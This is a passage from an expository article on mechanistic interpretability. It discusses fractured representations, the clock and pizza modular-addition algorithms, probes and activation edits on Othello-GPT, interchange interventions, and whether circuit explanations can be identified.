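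They also checked whether the disorder came from looking along the wrong axes. Redrawing the trained network's activity along its principal components made the pictures only slightly more orderly. Changing the weights along random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes, gave the same contrast between the two networks. The disorder also appeared in networks with only ReLU units, a standard type that outputs zero for negative inputs.

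### How far the skull generalises

The evolved network came from many generations of people choosing among mutated images, so a network whose mutations produced appealing variants was likely to leave more descendants. Selection could therefore favour the property that the weight changes measure, while the other network was trained only to match the pixels. It was also trained on just one skull, so little in its training favoured learning symmetry as a rule. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on many skulls to see whether the representation becomes unified.

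Gradient descent may not be the main cause either. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study that used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce existing Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without people guiding the search. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals. This hints that aiming at a fixed target matters more than the training algorithm. Kumar and colleagues' own detailed comparisons cover three images, so a claim about a training method would also need many more training runs.

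The extension to large language models rests mostly on behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials but failed all three with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Kumar and colleagues infer that it used different procedures for different objects. But a single procedure for adding would also fail if it received less reliable counts for animals, so these answers don't distinguish a split representation from a noisy one. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake, which Kumar and colleagues say could mean either that its arithmetic had become unified or that its training had covered more cases.

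Later experiments suggest that fracture comes in degrees. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of people. Changing the weights of one resulting network, which drew a skull, altered the image fairly smoothly, and most versions still looked like skulls. But no weight neatly controlled a feature such as the mouth or eyes, so the network falls between the two that Kumar and colleagues compared. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions, but only within a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns.

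Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training objective instead. A second network tries to compress and reconstruct the main network's activations, and its errors become a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

The penalty favours regular activations because they are easier to compress. Networks trained with and without the penalty drew almost the same butterfly, but the hidden units of the network trained with it produced more regular pictures.

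Sheppard and colleagues also trained small transformers on division modulo 97, a task on which networks often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. Over eight runs, the most effective version of the penalty cut the median number of steps needed to reach 99% accuracy on new problems by a factor of about 12. This is evidence that encouraging regularity helps a network generalise sooner. It doesn't show that the unpenalised network ended up with a worse representation, because that network eventually reached the same accuracy.

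### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can also differ in kind without either being disorganised. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like hours on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. Small transformers that learn this task often place each number $a$ on a circle, at the point $(\cos ka, \sin ka)$. Here $k = 2\pi j/p$, where $p$ is the modulus and $j$ is a whole number called the frequency. A network usually has several such circles with different frequencies.

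Researchers had found that some networks add the two angles by multiplying coordinates, using identities such as $\cos k(a+b) = \cos ka\cos kb - \sin ka\sin kb$. The network then gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos k(a+b-c)$$

which is highest when $c$ is correct. This is the *clock* algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that similar networks often use a different one, the *pizza* algorithm. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains, a pizza network starts by averaging the two points:

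$$\tfrac12\big[(\cos ka,\sin ka)+(\cos kb,\sin kb)\big] = \cos\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The average points along half the required angle (or directly opposite, if the first factor is negative). The MLP doubles the angle, and the score for answer $c$ becomes

$$\Big|\cos\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos k(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor depends on the difference between the two numbers, which has no bearing on the right answer.

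Accuracy can't separate the algorithms if both networks solve the task, and a linear probe for position on the circle would work on both sets of embeddings. The average score of the correct answer does differ: at a single frequency, it is 1 for the clock and about 0.64 for the pizza, because the extra factor averages about $2/\pi$ over all pairs of numbers. But a clock network with output weights 36% smaller would have the same average as the pizza network, so the gap could be a difference of degree.

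A researcher can tell the clock and pizza algorithms apart by keeping the sum of the two inputs fixed and varying their difference. With modulus 59 and frequency 1, the clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 for both 15 + 15 and 0 + 30, while the pizza gives it 1 for 15 + 15 and 0.03 for 0 + 30. At frequency 2, the pizza's score is close to 1 for both, so a pizza network can use a circle at one frequency to make up for low scores at another.

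*The Clock and the Pizza* reports that networks switch sharply between the two algorithms as network width and attention strength vary. This suggests that the algorithms differ in kind rather than degree. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which describes how remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only whole number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.

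In the networks, each group of neurons that share a frequency picks out a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers. With modulus 59 and frequency 15, the spacing is 59/15, or about 3.93, so a neuron that responds strongly to $a$ also responds strongly to $a+4$ and $a-4$. Combining groups with different frequencies singles out the answer. The paper reports this pattern in both a clock network and a pizza network from the earlier study.

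Both descriptions can be correct, because the networks differ in how they combine two numbers but share a way of narrowing down the answer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* examines in finer detail how the MLP doubles the angle, which the earlier study had checked only by listing the MLP's output for every input. At that finer level, two pizza networks might also differ. A claim that two representations differ in kind therefore has to specify the level of description.

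It also doesn't follow that either algorithm is defective. The pizza algorithm's extra factor would be a weakness only if it caused errors. The formula implies that a pizza network with few frequencies should make errors most often on pairs for which the factor is small at every frequency.

### Good orbits, bad forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has learned Newtonian mechanics. Kepler described orbits accurately without knowing the law of gravity, so accurate predictions alone don't show that a network has learned it. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

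Their *inductive bias probe* tests how the network generalises from new training data, whereas an ordinary probe reads its activations. The researchers first define the *state*, the variables that are relevant under a given theory. For Newtonian mechanics, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They then fine-tune copies of the network on many small artificial datasets whose outputs depend only on the state, and compare the copies' predictions on other inputs. If the network already organises its inputs by state, these predictions should depend on the state too.

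With a limited number of states and yes/no outputs, the test comes down to two quantities:

$$R = P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x') \mid \text{same state}\big), \qquad D = P\big(\hat m(x)\neq\hat m(x') \mid \text{different states}\big)$$

Here $\hat m$ is a fine-tuned copy, and $x$ and $x'$ are two inputs. A low $R$ means the network splits what should be a single state, while a low $D$ means it merges states that should be separate. A single accuracy score would combine these two faults.

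The orbit network did poorly on a version of this test for continuous quantities. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, then searched for a formula that summarised its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. The search produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's law. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, where $m_1$ is one of the two masses. For a comparison model that received the true state, the search found the correct law every time.

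Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used different laws for different samples. Two features of the test make this less certain. First, the force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but its positions reveal little about that mass, which has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun. Second, the comparison model was given the masses directly. These features could account for some of the error in the network's predictions, but not for its failure to capture how force falls with distance.

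A search for formulas can also give unstable results when the predictions are noisy, so finding five strange formulas doesn't necessarily mean the model learned five separate laws. To measure how much of the instability comes from noise alone, researchers could add noise to the comparison model's predictions until they are as inaccurate as the studied model's, then repeat the search.

The results for the board game Othello show more specifically what the networks learned instead. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network to predict the next move in a game, and about 90% of each network's top predictions were legal. The state here is the position of all the pieces. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70 for $R$ and 0.62 for $D$. A transformer fine-tuned from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves hadn't made the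 network any better at organising games by the position of their pieces.

The networks tended to merge boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. This suggests a coarser representation suited to next-move prediction, not just a noisy picture of the full board.

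Other researchers had used ordinary probes to decode the board from the activations of a network trained on Othello. The findings are compatible, because a probe can decode information that a network doesn't build on when it learns a new task. But a poor result after fine-tuning may also depend on the fine-tuning method, so it doesn't prove the original network lacked the information.

### Predicting a failure

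A claim that a representation is defective is most convincing when it predicts a specific failure that a merely weaker representation would not produce. Vafa and colleagues made a start on this by giving the Othello networks new tasks, such as judging which player has more pieces. Networks with better scores on the inductive bias probe generally did better on these tasks, but the comparison included only five types of network.

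In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) derived a prediction from the hypothesis about fractured and entangled representations, which they had helped to formulate. If a network's features are entangled, training it on one part of its input should damage its output elsewhere. To test this, they repeatedly trained the skull networks to open the mouth and close it again, using only pixels from part of the image. After each cycle, they measured the error on the rest of the skull.

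The evolved network kept the rest of the face intact over 30 cycles, while the image from the gradient-trained network steadily deteriorated. Butterfly and apple networks showed the same contrast. Lehman and Stanley had searched over the gradient-trained networks' size, activation function and training method and reported the best result, so poor settings did not put these networks at a disadvantage.

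Two controls help rule out the explanation that gradient-trained networks are simply fragile. When the new target was a skull with an X painted on one side, which doesn't fit the evolved network's organisation, both networks forgot a great deal. In a simpler experiment, networks learned the V-shaped function $y=|x|$ and then had to rescale the whole output. Any network can do this by changing its last layer, and the gradient-trained networks forgot much less than they had on other tasks.

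The changes to the mouth originally came from adjusting a weight in the evolved network, which could have given that network an advantage. Lehman and Stanley therefore had an image-editing model draw a smaller nose and a different open mouth. The evolved network still forgot less, though the edited targets they tried did not all work equally well.

The V-shaped function also shows which part of the hypothesis these experiments test. Consider the function

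$$y = k_1\max(0,x) + k_2\max(0,-x)$$

with $k_1$ and $k_2$ both starting at 1. This network is fractured, because it stores the slope of each side separately, but the two sides aren't entangled. Training on positive $x$ changes $k_1$ and leaves $k_2$ alone, so the network forgets nothing about the left side. Forgetting is therefore evidence of entanglement. Fracture predicts a different failure, in which a change learned on one side doesn't carry over to the other.

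In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, Thomas (2025) similarly argues on theoretical grounds that training for predictive accuracy can leave a model with internal parts that fit the observations but don't respond properly when someone edits one of them.

The same reasoning applies to the language model that could add pencils but not chickens. A researcher could fine-tune it to write totals in an unfamiliar notation, using only sums about objects, and then give it sums about animals. If the model has one procedure for adding but receives noisy counts for animals, it should use the new notation for both, with more wrong totals for animals. If it has separate procedures, it should tend to keep the old notation for animals, even when its total is right.

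## What further evidence would identify a mechanism?

Someone who claims to have found a mechanism has to name the intermediate variables that a network computes, locate them in particular layers and directions, and explain how later steps use them. A researcher can then test the claim by changing a variable's value and checking whether the output changes as the mechanism predicts.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

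The best-studied example is a small transformer that predicts moves in Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so the legal moves depend on the whole course of the game.

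In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each token named the tile where a player put a disc, and the model received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Training reduced the share of its top predictions that were illegal from 93.29% to 0.01%. To check whether the model had memorised games, they trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

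*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the next step with a story. A crow outside your window hears you call out the moves of many games but never sees the board. One day it starts calling out legal moves itself. Outside, you find two kinds of seed laid out in a grid that matches the current position. Finding the seeds is like a successful probe. You would have better evidence if you moved one seed and the crow's calls changed to suit the new position. Li and colleagues tried both kinds of test on Othello-GPT.

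The probes classified each tile as black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" is wrong 47% of the time. On a network with random weights, linear probes were wrong 27% of the time at the best layer. This is not surprising, because whether a tile is filled depends only on whether its token has appeared. A probe that recognised every empty tile and guessed the colours of the rest would be wrong about 23.5% of the time. Linear probes on the trained network did only slightly better than that, at 20.4%.

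Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% on the trained network and 25.4% on the random one, so the probe's extra power alone can't explain its success. Training had arranged the activations so that a small non-linear probe could read the colours from them.

To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues edited the activation $x$ at the latest move until the probe reported a different state for one chosen tile. They did this by gradient descent:

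$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial\,\mathcal{L}\big(p(x),\,B'\big)}{\partial x}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probe's output, $B'$ is the board with that tile changed, $\mathcal{L}$ is the probe's loss and $\alpha$ is the step size. If the edited board had $N$ legal moves, they compared these with the model's top $N$ predictions and counted wrong inclusions and omissions. Without the edit, there were 2.68 errors per case on average, because the model was still predicting moves for the original board. With the edit, there were 0.12.

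In a repeat of the test on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These positions can't have appeared in training, so the result is hard to explain by saying the model only learned which moves tend to follow which sequences.

The edit worked best when repeated at every layer from the fourth onwards. In one example, after an edit at a single layer, the next layer restored the tile's original state. Later layers can still read unedited activations from earlier moves, so the model has more than one source of information about the board.

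### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was essentially non-linear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been trained to predict the wrong variable. In their tests, a linear probe that classified squares as black, white or empty reached at most 75.0% accuracy. When they relabelled each disc as belonging to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), a linear probe reached 99.6%.

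The equal-means theorem from earlier helps explain the gap. Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc that belongs to the current player and $-1$ for one that belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be $+1$ on Black's turns and $-1$ on White's. A disc's colour is then $c = m\,t$, with $+1$ for black. Suppose the activation is

$$h = m\,u + t\,v + \text{noise}$$

for two directions $u$ and $v$. Black discs are "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's. If the two cases are equally common, the terms cancel and the average activation for black discs is the same as for white ones. The mean activation difference for colour is zero, and no linear probe has a lower expected loss than a constant, although the activation contains everything needed to work out the colour. A probe with a hidden layer can combine $m$ and $t$, which would explain why Li and colleagues' non-linear probes succeeded.

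The model's representation of the board was fine, but it used a different variable from the one a human spectator would choose. A researcher who saw only the first linear probe's results might therefore have decided that the representation was poor.

The new variable also made the edit simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer, with no gradient descent, and reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which further supports the new variable.

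Nanda and colleagues traced part of how the model computes whether a tile is empty. Heads in the first layer copy information about each played move to later positions. The vector they write for a move points almost directly against the probe's "empty" direction for that tile, with an average cosine of −0.86. A probe for empty tiles was 76.8% accurate before this attention step and 98.9% after it. This evidence comes much closer to identifying a mechanism than a probe score does, because it shows which components write the variable and what information they use.

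If the model first works out the board and then derives the legal moves, the board should be complete at an earlier layer than the moves. But from about the middle of the game onwards, the model often has all the legal moves right before the first layer where the probes recover the whole board. This also happened when Nanda and colleagues required only 90% of the tiles to be correct, or only the tiles that make the moves legal.

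Late in the game most tiles are full, so a simpler rule based on which tiles are empty and what surrounds them may often be enough. Yet editing the model's representation of the board still changed its predicted moves in late positions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may contain several circuits for the same task, or that early layers may make a rough prediction that later layers refine using the board.

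### One algorithm or many local rules?

The edits show that the board affects the predicted moves, but not how the model gets from the list of moves to the board, or from the board to the legal moves. An interim report from 2024, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argues that the model combines many rules that each cover a small part of the board and are often but not always correct. A person would probably replay the game one move at a time instead.

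Roughly, one rule in the first two layers shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" if someone has played A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the current player, and the model then takes more layers to reach the right state for those tiles.

The second step also appears to involve local rules. A move is legal when it completes one of 1,036 patterns, such as an empty tile followed by two of the opponent's discs and one of the player's own. The report identifies 610 neurons that detect groups of these patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and a perfect score is 1.) Switching off one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average. Switching one off in the last layer raised the probability by 15%, so those neurons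 suppress legal moves. The report suggests that they help even out the probabilities, since every legal move was equally likely in the training games.

These effects match the neurons' proposed roles, but the report acknowledges that they don't rule out a more compact algorithm operating alongside the rules. Commenters also questioned whether a collection of rules and an algorithm are really alternatives. One pointed out that a short program for checking legal moves compiles into a long series of local checks. If a processor ran all the checks at once, an observer might see only a mass of unrelated rules. On this view, the rules amount to an algorithm if a short description can generate them all.

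Another commenter explained why a transformer can't easily replay the game. Suppose the model finishes computing the board at layer 5. At the next move, it could read that finished board only at layer 6 or later, which is too late to help compute the new board at layer 5. A game can last 60 moves, and the model has only eight layers, so it may be able to pass only partial and provisional information between moves.

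This dispute is partly about what counts as an algorithm, but researchers could test whether what the model learned has a short description. Othello's rules are the same in every row and direction, so they could check whether the rule for A4, B4 and C4 reappears, shifted and rotated, across the board, or whether the model learned an unrelated set of exceptions for each area.

Later papers have mostly kept the idea of an internal board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models trained on Othello learned similar board features, with up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout without supervision. This makes it less likely that the board representation was peculiar to one network, but it doesn't explain how any of the models compute it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for neurons that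 follow rules and still describes the model as updating its board before predicting moves. Rule-following neurons are compatible with this two-step process if many local rules carry out each step.

### Swapping values between runs

The Othello edits changed activations until a probe gave the desired output. An *interchange intervention* instead uses a value that the network computed itself. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the activation that supposedly holds some variable from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. The researcher then makes the same swap in the proposed algorithm and checks whether its output matches the network's.

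*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task in which the network sees four items and must report whether "are the first two equal?" and "are the last two equal?" have the same answer. One possible algorithm computes the two answers separately and then compares them. Suppose the first input is (a, a, b, c) and the second is (d, e, f, f).

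| Run | First two equal? | Last two equal? | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | yes | no | different |
| Second input | no | yes | different |
| First input, with the left answer copied from the second | no | no | same |

Both ordinary runs should produce "different", but the algorithm predicts "same" after the swap. Pairs like this make the test demanding, because a swap that had no effect, or that only carried over the second input's final answer, would still produce "different" and fail.

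The share of swaps on which network and algorithm agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. For $n$ pairs of inputs $(x_i, x'_i)$ and a variable $v$,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N(x_i;\, v \leftarrow x'_i) = A(x_i;\, v \leftarrow x'_i)\,\big]$$

where $N$ is the network's output on $x_i$ after the researcher copies $v$ from the run on $x'_i$, $A$ is the algorithm's output after the same swap, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if they agree and 0 otherwise.

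The researcher also has to decide which part of the activation holds $v$. A variable seldom occupies a few neurons of its own, so a common method, distributed alignment search, applies a reversible map $\phi$ to the activation, swaps some of the resulting coordinates, and then maps the activation back. $\phi$ is usually a rotation, which assumes that the variable lies along linear directions. Gradient descent finds the rotation that makes the network agree with the algorithm as often as possible on training pairs. Because the map is fitted, much like a probe, the researcher needs held-out pairs to score it.

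### When several circuits fit

Interventions can still leave more than one explanation standing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. The input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal components copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B$$

A common way to test a proposed circuit is to set every component outside it to 0 and check whether the output stays the same. The circuit with only $A$ passes this test, since $Y = A = X$ when $B$ is 0. The circuit with only $B$ passes for the same reason, and so does the circuit with both.

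The next test sets one component of the intact network to a chosen value and compares the result with each circuit's prediction. A circuit keeps every component outside it at 0, so it predicts no effect from changing one of them.

| | Output for X = 0 and X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual network** | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
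| Circuit with A and B | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with neither | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the circuit with both components matches the network in every column. Setting $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0 is an interchange intervention, because it copies the value $A$ would have had on the other input.

Two popular shortcuts fail here. Preferring the smallest circuit would rule out the correct one and leave the other two tied, and no preference that treats $A$ and $B$ alike could break the tie. Switching off only $A$ or only $B$ in the intact network doesn't change the output, so a researcher who tests one component at a time might conclude that the network uses neither.

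In statistical terms, the first test doesn't make the circuit *identifiable*, since the evidence fails to single out one explanation. The paper defines this for any method that compares explanations with a network. Let $\mu$ be a distribution over questions $q$ about the network, such as "what is the output if $A$ is set to 1?", and let $D$ measure the error in an answer. The average error of an explanation $e$ is

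$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{answer predicted by } e)\big]$$

The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate minimises $L_\mu$, perhaps ignoring harmless differences such as a rotation of the coordinates. If the questions are interchange interventions and each wrong answer counts as one error, interchange intervention accuracy is $1 - L_\mu$.

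New kinds of question can help distinguish the three circuits. More inputs for the same questions would not, because the circuits would agree on all of them. If several explanations fit perfectly, additional questions can rule some out but can't add new ones. If several remain, the paper recommends reporting all of them. In the example, a researcher who had run only the first test should report that either pathway is sufficient.

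The example is easy because we know which interventions will separate the candidates. In a large network, two pathways might duplicate each other on only some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which intervention will reveal the duplication. Othello-GPT may be such a case late in the game. Editing its internal representation of the board changes the predicted moves, just as setting $A$ to 1 changes $Y$, but a second pathway that doesn't need the whole board could still produce the same moves on ordinary runs.

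### How flexible may the matching be?

The choice of the map $\phi$ also creates ambiguity. Restricting $\phi$ to rotations rules out any variable that the network stores in a non-linear form, but allowing any reversible map makes the test meaningless. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, for any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it, some reversible map matches the two with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

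The argument depends mainly on two of its assumptions. The first is that different inputs always produce different activations, so a flexible enough map can identify the input from the activation and compute the algorithm's variables itself. The second is that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it, so after a swap the map can produce an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The remaining assumptions are that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the network solves the task. The first part of this argument resembles Pimentel and colleagues' point that a perfect probe could recover the same information from a random network as from a trained one.

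The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. When the task was comparing pairs, the most flexible maps reached over 80% accuracy on a randomly initialised network, where guessing would give about 50%. In trained networks, rotations matched the algorithm well in early layers and poorly in the third. This difference disappeared with non-linear maps, so a researcher would have located the variables in the early layers using rotations but in every layer using non-linear maps.

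Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or second of the pair. With non-linear maps, the algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialised models of every size tested. For a 410-million-parameter model, the match was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. With linear maps, accuracy rose roughly as the model's performance did.

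Linear maps look more trustworthy on this evidence. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself did, so they too may have learned part of it. The *non-linear representation dilemma* is that allowing only linear maps may miss real variables, while allowing any map means a match proves nothing, and there is no agreed way to choose an intermediate restriction.

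The Othello results show that a non-linear readout can provide evidence about what a network has learned. Li and colleagues' non-linear probes had much lower error rates on trained networks than on random ones, so their success depended on training. The flexible maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments worked on both, so they gave no evidence about what training had produced.

Testing on new material can also expose an overly flexible map. When the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data, the match failed. A map that captured a general variable for the order of names should have worked on new names too. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that a researcher can learn one from limited data that works on unseen inputs.

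### Judging an explanation by what it predicts

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a network has no single correct explanation, because people want explanations for different purposes. Someone who wants to predict errors on unusual boards needs a different description from someone who wants to control the next move. But once a researcher has fixed the questions, the permitted kinds of explanation and the measure of error, it is a matter of fact which explanation does best. A good explanation should predict how the network responds to interventions and inputs that nobody used to construct it.

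The paper argues that identifiability matters even if, as a realist might object, the network carries out one particular algorithm and interpretability should aim to find it. A realist still needs evidence that excludes the other candidates. A useful explanation also still needs the random-network controls described earlier. Barez and colleagues note similar calls for reproducible and falsifiable interpretability claims.

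*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* describes a plan to rebuild Othello-GPT by hand from the discovered rules, and also suggests studying the model's rare illegal moves. If the local rules are the mechanism, those mistakes should occur on boards where the rules give wrong results and nothing later corrects them. A rebuilt model that made the same mistakes as the original would be much stronger evidence than one that only predicted legal moves, because any correct Othello program can do that.
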